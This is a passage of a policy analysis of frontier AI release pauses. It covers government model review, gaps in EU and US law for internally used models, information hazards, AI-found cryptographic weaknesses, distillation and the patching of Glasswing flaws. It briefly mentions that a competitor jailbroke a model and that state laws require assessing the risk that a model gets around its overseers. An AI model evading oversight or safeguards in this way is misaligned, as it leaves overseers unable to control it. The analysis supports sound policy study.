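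OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. The first group had 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report that Quartz summarises, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI accepted the arrangement but publicly objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

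A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported on 7 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model two days later, after a 13-day preview. Axios described the request as being about who could use the model at launch, which is separate from what OpenAI's own staff did with it.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It was formally voluntary, but the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models off the market. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration. A company in that position would have had good reason to doubt that it could safely refuse.

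### The voluntary review

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that called for a voluntary process to test advanced models before release and explicitly avoided a licensing regime. On 4 August the White House presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the text, so the details below come from people who know about the discussions, mainly as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

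The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind the decision may be classified. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, including the Chinese models that worry US officials most. Developers of open models fear that customers will prefer products that look government-approved.

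A company can give the government a qualifying model for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, so the review comes late, when the company's engineers may already have been using the model internally for months.

During the review, the submitted model reportedly sits in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", in wording Nolan takes from Axios. Nolan reads this as a possible limit on a company's use of its own frontier model. Such a limit would go further than the June order because it would apply to staff of every nationality. The wording could also mean only that employees cannot freely access the copy under test.

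Gemini 4 Argon offers some evidence for the smaller reading, since Google took part in the voluntary process and its employees still used the model before the public could. Any limits that applied may have kept Google's staff from using the model for part of the period before release, but evidently not for all of it.

Even a strict limit on staff would do little under a release pause, because the review begins when a company submits a model it intends to release. As far as the published accounts show, a developer that plans to keep a model inside has no reason to submit it.

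Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants stronger federal rules, criticized the secrecy, arguing that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

### What sets off a duty under the laws

Legislation is easier to examine because the text is public. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT went through the main European and American rules in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which they completed in January 2026. Sorting the duties they describe by the stage that triggers each one gives roughly this picture:

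| | Training or development | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and its code of practice** | Companies that sign the code must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life | Partly covered, with an unclear exemption for research | A detailed report on the model's capabilities and test results |
| **California's SB 53** | Large developers must publish a safety framework | Risk review before "extensive" use, and a confidential summary to the state each quarter | A public transparency report on the model |
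| **New York's RAISE Act** | Large developers must register with the state and publish a framework | As in California | As in California |

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models kept inside a company. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system, which suggests that internal deployment counts. But another article exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. A developer that uses a model internally to help build its successor could plausibly claim this exemption, because that use is also research and development.

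The code of practice closes part of this gap for the companies that sign it. They must report serious incidents even if the model involved never leaves the company. But the detailed report on a model is due only when the company places it on the market. Kwon and Casper found that for a model kept inside the company, European regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures.

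SB 53 applies to a company once it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and it imposes heavier duties on those companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the public transparency report. But the company's published framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and say whether they involved internal use.

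New York's law is nearly identical on these points, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years. This filing requirement is the clearest case of a duty that begins before any release. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

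Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits are required even in years when a developer releases nothing. Their value during a release pause would depend on whether the auditors examine models that only employees use.

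### Where internal models slip through

Kwon and Casper trace the weaknesses to an assumption from product safety law that a company develops a product and then sells it, with most of the risk arising after the sale. They find three kinds of gap.

Some rules leave it unclear whether they apply to an internal model. California and New York both require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. "Extensively" could refer to how many employees use the model, how many hours it runs or how much the company depends on its work. A developer that has 50 researchers running a new model around the clock could call this testing rather than extensive use.

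Other rules assume that a model stays the same between assessments. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be considerably more capable. If the company judged each change too small to matter, it had no duty to disclose any of them. The quarterly summary comes later and doesn't include the underlying test data. The European code ties reassessment to changes in the model, but the company still decides whether a change is significant.

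Regulators may still not know that a model exists. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, officials could demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which developer to ask. The bill's main penalty would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a very capable model internally for years, in breach of its duty to take part in the programme, and be caught only if an employee reported it or the company eventually released the model. New York's registration rule helps a little because it identifies the developers, though not the models they are running.

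The gap in regulators' knowledge seems the most serious of these for a release pause. A legislature could define "extensively" in an amendment and ask for monthly reports, but neither would help much if the only information about an internal model came from the company using it.

### Do these rules reward keeping a model inside?

Kwon and Casper warn that if oversight focuses on release, the most capable systems may stay inside companies, where oversight is weakest. If some duties apply only when a company sells a model, the company can avoid them by keeping the model for its own use.

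These rules probably give developers too little reason to keep an ordinary commercial model in-house. Doing so lets a developer in California avoid writing a public report, and lets one taking part in the federal review avoid a wait of up to 30 days, but the developer gives up all the income from sales. This fits what happened over the summer, when Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale the day after the controls ended and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two days after getting approval.

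The incentive should be stronger for a model used mainly for AI research, because the company loses less by not selling it and may not want competitors to have it anyway. But if the company already has commercial reasons for secrecy, it is hard to tell how much the law adds. Anthropic did not cite regulation as a reason for keeping Model 2 inside.

The June order may have given companies a better reason to hold models back than any of the statutes did. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government's letter arrived. If Anthropic had used the model only internally, Amazon would have had no public product to jailbreak, and Anthropic would have had no customers to cut off. A developer could conclude that it should release less, or that it should involve the government earlier, as Anthropic promised to do.

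The state laws answer part of the objection because they also cover internal use. Suppose a large developer in California trains a frontier model, uses it for a year and never sells it, as could happen to a model held back under the release pause Anthropic announced in November. The company must still publish its framework, review its risk assessments before using the model extensively, send the state four quarterly summaries and report any critical incident. It avoids only the transparency report, but that is the only one of these documents that would inform the public about this particular model. The summaries go to state officials in confidence, and Kwon and Casper found that neither California nor New York gives those officials an independent way to check them.

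In both states, the law still applies to a company that keeps a model inside, but the company's disclosures are confidential instead of public. The company must assess and report risks, but it does not need a regulator's permission to use the model. If a quarterly summary described a serious danger, the duty to send it would not by itself require the company to stop.

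## What is gained and lost when a dangerous capability is not shown?

When a developer reports on an internal model in confidence, as California and New York allow, a few officials learn about the model but the public does not. Such secrecy can prevent harm as well as cause it. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogues these hazards but does not weigh them against the benefits of openness. The catalogue is useful because people who call a capability too dangerous to show may be worried about different harms, and preventing each one takes a different kind of restriction.

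### What withholding can prevent

The most obvious worry is that an attacker gets a tool. Someone who can't write an exploit could ask Mythos for one. To prevent this, a company only has to control who uses the model and protect its weights from theft. It can still tell everyone what the model can do, as Anthropic did in April. Restricting a tool hurts defenders more in some fields than in others. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that a model can refuse dangerous requests in biology without hurting defenders much, but that in cybersecurity the people who repair software need many of the same skills as attackers.

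A company may also want to keep a method secret. Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for the risk from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A working exploit would be another example. Restricting access to the model does not help once the method is published, because readers no longer need the model. The company therefore has to leave out the details, though it can still announce that it has them. It also has to restrict access to the model that found the method, because otherwise someone can ask the model to find it again.

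The hardest aim to achieve is keeping rivals from learning that a result is possible. Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for a general idea that creates a risk even without detailed instructions. He points out that demonstrating that something can be done, such as building a nuclear bomb, may make it more likely that someone else will succeed. Once a rival laboratory knows that a line of research works, it can put its computing budget into it. To prevent this, a company has to hide the result's existence, which is hard to do while giving some outsiders access. Members of Project Glasswing, for example, would learn what Mythos can do by using it.

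The less a rival expected a capability, the more it learns from an announcement. A laboratory that already thought success 90% likely learns little, while one that thought it 5% likely may change its plans. Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos before long, so the largest of them probably learned little from its announcement. Criminals and smaller states may have learned more. Bostrom describes an attention hazard, in which pointing out an especially effective way to do harm increases the risk even if the information is already public, because attackers would otherwise have to search through many possibilities.

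Trying to keep an idea secret can also draw attention to it. An adversary who notices the effort may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### The case for carrying on with the work

These are reasons to withhold a capability, but a release pause also needs a reason to keep developing it. One reason is that a company can't study a model it hasn't built. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that they test their models' ability to break encryption so that they know what the models can do before release, and so that defenders have time to act on any weaknesses found. Much the same applies to research on whether strong models deceive their developers. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that using a model internally might help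 a company judge whether it behaves as intended, but prefers that companies first use the model on something less consequential than AI research.

Defenders can also use the model before the public can. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, Glasswing members, who now include NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within weeks.

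The remaining reason is that if a careful developer stops, a less careful one may overtake it. Bostrom describes similar reasoning in military research, where a leading country's discoveries will eventually leak, but a steady stream of new ones can keep it a few steps ahead. He adds, however, that secrets may leak faster as the gap grows, so that a country can never stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. In that case, faster research brings both sides more destructive weapons sooner without increasing the lead. Bostrom suggests that a leader might do best to advance at the slowest pace that keeps its lead acceptable. If AI secrets leak in the same way, the wish to stay ahead justifies some continued development, but not at full speed.

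The US government seems to have had doubts about unrestricted internal work too. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted the two companies to confine this research to tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency. The companies appear to be continuing their tests, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is convincing if adversaries have models nearly as good, but if they are a year behind, the research creates an attack that they could steal long before they could find it themselves.

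### What outsiders lose

Without access to a model, outsiders have to take the developer's word for much of what it can do, even when the developer has a commercial reason to exaggerate or play down its abilities. They also lose a reason to trust encryption systems, which, as OpenAI and Anthropic put it, "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That trust depends on the public hearing about attempts that succeed. If the companies with the best models keep their successful attacks secret, a year without a published attack is much weaker evidence that a system is secure.

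When a dangerous capability is not shown, legislators may learn about it later than intelligence agencies do. On 30 November, two Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked for a classified briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI and several government agencies on whether advanced AI could break encryption. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that they wrote only hours before Anthropic published its results on the subject. If heise's account is right, the NSA had already asked the companies to restrict their research by then. Other members of Congress may have known more than these two.

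Later releases may also arrive as larger jumps. Suppose a company improves its models every month but releases nothing for a year. Schools, employers and security teams would then have to adapt to twelve months of progress at once, with no experience of the models in between. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls withholding "non-robust" because it may work while the company keeps it up, but if a big jump does reach the public, people may be less prepared than after a series of small ones. Beyond the short term, the post considers the effect of delay on misuse unclear for roughly one to five years and probably harmful after that. These are tentative guesses, and nobody has measured how much better society adapts to small steps than to large ones.

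### Can published evidence replace access?

A developer can answer some of these objections by publishing evidence while keeping the model to itself. This worked very well in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that Anthropic's researchers had found using Mythos Preview. HAWK is a method for signing digital documents that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. The attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million ($2^{26}$), a loss of 26 bits of security.

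HAWK was still a candidate for a US standard, and no production system was at risk. ITWeb reports that HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day because the available repairs would have made it too large or too slow to compete. They could check the attack themselves, so they did not need access to Mythos to decide.

Most of what a model card (also called a system card) contains is harder to check. A reader of the Mythos Preview card could look up the OpenBSD flaw and its patch, but had to trust Anthropic's count of working Firefox exploits. Even a checkable result needs interpretation. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, points out that a formally verified proof does not necessarily have the security consequences people attribute to it.

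Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are harder to support than claims that it has one. A company can prove that its model finds software flaws by publishing a flaw the model found. But to show that the model can't help with some other kind of attack, the company can only report that its testers tried to get that help and failed. Someone else might succeed where they failed, as Amazon did when it jailbroke Fable 5.

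Companies could make their reports more informative by including failed attacks. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes a request for this from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which leading cryptographers formed in November to assess Anthropic's results. The group asked AI companies to say what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. With that information, a reader could tell a system that survived a thousand hours of attack from one that nobody had tested. But the reader would still depend on the company's choice of tests. So a model card can be good evidence that a danger exists, but it can't replace independent use as evidence that a danger is absent.

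### The bird flu papers

In 2011, biologists faced the question of how much to publish. Two teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people confirmed to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person.

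In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice dealt with what Bostrom calls the data hazard, but it came too late for the idea hazard because Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta that September, so other flu laboratories already knew that such a virus was possible.

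Defenders also wanted the details. Public-health scientists could use a list of the mutations to check samples from infected birds and perhaps notice a dangerous strain early. Critics replied that surveillance was too slow and patchy for the list to be much use. The board wanted officials to share the full papers with people who had a legitimate need for them, but the government could not set up a workable system, partly because of export controls and freedom-of-information law. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

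The board reversed its advice on 30 March, after reading revised papers and hearing more evidence. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had explained that his virus was less deadly than many people had assumed, since the ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

The board had better information when it reversed its recommendation, so the first recommendation may still have been reasonable. The reversal shows how hard it is to give details only to defenders when there are many of them in many countries and nobody has arranged in advance how to reach them.

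In January 2012 the flu researchers also voluntarily stopped this kind of experiment for 60 days, then extended the halt to about a year. Under the equivalent of a release pause, they would have carried on making new strains without publishing anything.

### Two cryptography disclosures in one week

The results Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 concerned lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on such problems. They replace older systems such as RSA, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break.

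An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size $n$, the number of steps grows roughly like $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c$, while the best earlier attacks take something like $2^{kn}$ for another constant $k$. The new method is therefore faster when $n is large enough, but at the key sizes people use, it is slower than the old attacks, which are already impractical. Researchers who reviewed the work told NPR that the necessary quantum computer would require more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

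Publishing this helped defenders considerably and gave attackers nothing they could use. The review group recommended continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining systems that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic's other three papers increased confidence in a type of lattice with less internal structure, which gives designers of future standards a place to look for safer options. Announcing only that lattice cryptography was weaker than expected would have given defenders none of this guidance, and might have persuaded some organisations to stay with RSA.

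CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* reports that on 15 November, about two weeks before publication, an Anthropic employee posted the 283-page draft in a chat channel for a cryptography workshop and asked members to share it only with close collaborators. Rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA, which the paper did not discuss, and Elon Musk repeated them to almost 240 million followers. Security teams lost sleep over contingency plans. The mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that the result had never needed such secrecy. Anthropic had good reason to let outside experts check the draft first, but it could have said publicly much sooner that the result posed no practical danger.

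On 2 December, two days after the papers appeared, the NSA warned of discoveries that affect encryption now in use. An American official said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's lattice results, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and "valid" in CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. American and British officials agreed that it was not an immediate and widespread threat.

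OpenAI and Anthropic gave a little more detail three days later. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not say how much of the work the models had done. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop anyone using them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

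This protects the method but reveals that a result is possible. A hostile intelligence agency now knows that the weaknesses are mathematical, that the new standards do not share them, and that two companies found such weaknesses independently, which suggests that finding them doesn't depend on luck. It is uncertain how much this helps the agency. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already written on 25 November that AI companies were almost certainly withholding major cryptographic discoveries, so a well-informed adversary may have been looking anyway.

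Defenders can do a lot without the details, because a replacement for the older encryption already exists. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the NSA told operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use, update their connections to approved settings and identify equipment they cannot patch. They should isolate and monitor whatever they can't fix straight away. Flu scientists needed the list of mutations to know what to look for, but an administrator can replace an old encryption system without knowing exactly what is wrong with it.

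The administrator does need to know how urgent the work is, but the public evidence is confusing. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, still asks organisations to complete their highest-priority work by the start of 2031, and Whitehouse called that timetable sufficient. The companies may be reacting to a danger they understand better than anyone else, or upgrading may be easier for them than for a hospital or a power grid. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing more about the discovery.

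Replacing the encryption will not protect data that someone has already copied. The NSA warns in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. If the unpublished weaknesses affect that information, keeping the method secret is its only remaining protection.

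## How long does withholding a model keep its capability scarce?

A secret method of attack protects people only until someone else finds it, and much the same is true of a withheld model. The developer has a head start, which ends when a rival builds the same capability, distils it from the developer's model or steals it, whichever happens first. If we count each time from the day the developer first has the capability, the head start is

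$$H = \min(T_{\text{build}},\ T_{\text{distil}},\ T_{\text{steal}})$$

Rivals here include hostile states and criminals as well as companies. Defenders get less time than $H$, because they have to wait for access. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before Glasswing members got it. If a rival had matched the model six months after staff began using it, the members would have had access for about four and a half months by then.

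Closing one route to a capability helps less than it might seem, because scarcity ends as soon as anyone else gets the capability by any route. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that in any month there is an 8% chance that a rival builds the capability, a 5% chance that one distils it and a 2% chance that someone steals it, all independent. The chance that the capability is still scarce after six months is $(0.92 \times 0.95 \times 0.98)^6$, or about 39%. Blocking distillation completely raises this to only 54%, so the developer would still lose its head start within six months almost half the time. The example also keeps the chance of building constant, when it should rise as rivals improve.

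A release pause works best against distillation, because rivals who can't query the model can't train their own models on its outputs. It probably also slows rivals who develop the capability independently a little, because they can't use the model for programming and research, and under a strict pause they may not learn that the capability is possible. A pause does nothing to prevent theft and may make it more attractive, since nobody can buy access to the capability.

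### How quickly others catch up

Open-weight models provide the best public evidence on how quickly others catch up, because outsiders can test them and anyone with enough chips can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the release of the weights of a major model that matches it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, matching Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

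Most other estimates are a bit longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks models can complete, which is close to Epoch AI's four months. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers can't train on private test questions.

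All of these lags date from when rivals could buy and study the leading models. Raschka also counts from public release and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Both points suggest that a release pause would give a longer head start than the usual two to six months, though it is hard to say how much longer.

Rival American companies caught up quickly too. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability, slightly sooner than the earliest date Logan Graham had predicted. Google's Argon followed at the end of September. But these companies also restricted their models' strongest hacking abilities, so catching up did not give criminals the capability. Defenders keep their head start until someone careless or hostile catches up.

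Running the best open-weight models is also expensive. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a Mozilla hardware comparison in which the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points lower on a common index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower. A small criminal group that wants to run its own model is therefore further behind than a state or a large company.

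### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hacking gap

General scores can understate how far a model lags at hacking. In the summer, Kimi K3 was three months behind overall but much further behind at hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had the model carry out a simulated attack on a company network. It completed the attack at least once, but on average it reached only step 17, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. The two bodies still judged that someone who gave it an initial foothold could use it to attack small, weakly defended companies.

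In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, having deliberately weakened its hacking skills. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while keeping general programming. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the scores were as follows:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| The previous model | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
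| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (The Indian Express) gives the two K3.1 Pro scores, and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the earlier model's.

Removing the hacking material took away 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger if we count failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Either way, most of the improvement in hacking remained, presumably because it came from better programming. Anthropic had the same difficulty separating the two skills in Mythos Preview.

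Both Kimi models seem to share a base. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the new model differs from Kimi K3 mainly in its later training, especially the amount of reinforcement learning. So Moonshot probably didn't need to train a new base model to get from 33% to 90.5% in about three months. This makes a long head start less likely, because Kimi K3's weights are public and other groups with enough chips could try similar training. They could also train hacking material back into K3.1 Pro.

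Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This form of withholding loosens over time, because whenever a closed model becomes better at hacking, Moonshot can release a stronger open one without breaking its rule.

### Could weaker models already do what Mythos did?

Some security researchers doubted that Anthropic had much of a head start to protect. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The security company AISLE had run a related test in April, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), in which it gave small, cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models recognised the main FreeBSD flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active weights, and a small open-weight model reconstructed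 much of the reasoning behind the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code. Mythos Preview had to search an entire operating system for the flaws, which is much harder, and could then turn flaws into working attacks. AISLE also sells its own AI system for finding flaws, so it had some interest in arguing that the model matters less than the system around it. The test is good evidence that small models can understand these flaws, but weak evidence that an attacker could have used small models in place of Mythos.

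A better test of attack skills came in October, when the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the source code, but users had not yet received the update. Writing Firefox exploits was one of the skills that had set Mythos Preview apart, and an open-weight model could do a version of it less than seven months after Anthropic's announcement. The match is partial because a published fix shows an attacker where to look, while Mythos Preview can also find flaws nobody has noticed.

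### How much does distillation explain?

To distil a model, a rival has to send it a very large number of questions. The developer will try to block this, so the rival may spread the questions over many accounts. Forkast mentions Anthropic's accusation involving about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A model's reasoning is especially useful for training, so OpenAI hides it and people have tried to extract it.

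On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, separately accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 with the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. The technique is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

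The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The dates suggest that copying Fable played the smaller role in Kimi K3's development. Anthropic sold Fable 5 for three days in June before the export order, and again from 1 July. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July, so it had about 18 days to collect Fable's answers as an ordinary customer. That might be enough to refine a model late in training, but it can't account for most of what went into a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot could have copied older Claude models for much longer.

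The Decoder cites Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation. This makes sense if Fable's safeguards blocked most requests for hacking help, because the copied answers would have contained little about hacking. However, the later K3.1 Pro scored 81% with hacking material removed, so a company that copies only a guarded model's harmless programming answers may still get a capable hacking model. If so, safeguards protect against distillation less well than against an ordinary malicious customer.

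A release pause would close that gap by withholding the harmless answers too. Rivals could still distil the last model on sale, but they would have to develop any capabilities beyond it themselves. If the developer gave partners limited access, it would also have to monitor their accounts.

### Do defenders use the time?

A head start is worth little if nobody repairs anything. Imagine that defenders know of 1,000 flaws, repair 50 a month and have six months before an attacker gets the same tool:

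$$1{,}000 - 50 \times 6 = 700$$

When the six-month head start ends, 700 flaws are still open, and fixing them at 50 a month would take another 14 months. Doubling either the head start or the repair rate would leave 400 open, so paying for more people to fix software could do as much good as another six months of secrecy.

Project Glasswing has had a mixed record, but large companies with their own security staff did well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft, another member, had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, after averaging around 100 a month the year before. Microsoft also uses other AI tools, so not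 all of the increase is due to Mythos.

Open-source software has gone much more slowly. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and in the first month some asked Anthropic to report flaws less quickly. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its findings and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, went through the ledger and got different totals, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports:

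| As of 2 November 2026 | Anthropic's dashboard | VulnCheck's count |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | Not counted separately |
| Reported to maintainers but not fixed | 4,458 | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 629 | 217 |

It isn't clear why the fix counts differ so much. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a flaw as patched once a fix has landed after the report. Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in the ledger, which may be out of date. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) describes a similar, earlier mismatch from around the start of September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202.

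Anthropic's count of fixed flaws, the more favorable of the two, rose from 421 to 629 in a little over two months, or by roughly 90 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to work through the 4,458 open reports, even if no new ones arrived. VulnCheck counted only 15 more fixes in the same period.

But not all of those reports describe real or serious flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were confirmed but minor. Garrity's earlier analysis found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. The backlog of dangerous flaws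 must be much smaller than 4,458, though outsiders can't tell how much smaller while most of the details are secret.

Attackers also use very few of the flaws that people discover. Of roughly 95,000 that had received public identifiers by mid-November, Hackaday counts only about 200 on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. Garrity told Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing year over year, even though the number recorded was far higher. This is reassuring about 2026, but I wouldn't rely on it too heavily as a forecast, because most attackers this year have not had a tool as good as Mythos. The head start is meant to give people time to prepare for when they do.

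Patches can help attackers for a while. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance says in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a patch gives an attacker a blueprint for an exploit. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google has found at least one operation that turns new patches into working attacks without a human. A flaw therefore remains a risk until users install the patch, and neither column in the table measures installation.

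Keeping the flaws secret for longer doesn't solve this, because other people find them too. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen an AI tool find a flaw that another researcher later found independently. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. People who didn't intend to tell the maintainers may have rediscovered other flaws.

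### When someone steals the capability

The US National Security Agency failed to keep its stockpile of hacking tools secret. It had built an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and the *Washington Post* reported that the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. After a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tools, Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, reportedly because the agency had warned it. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April.

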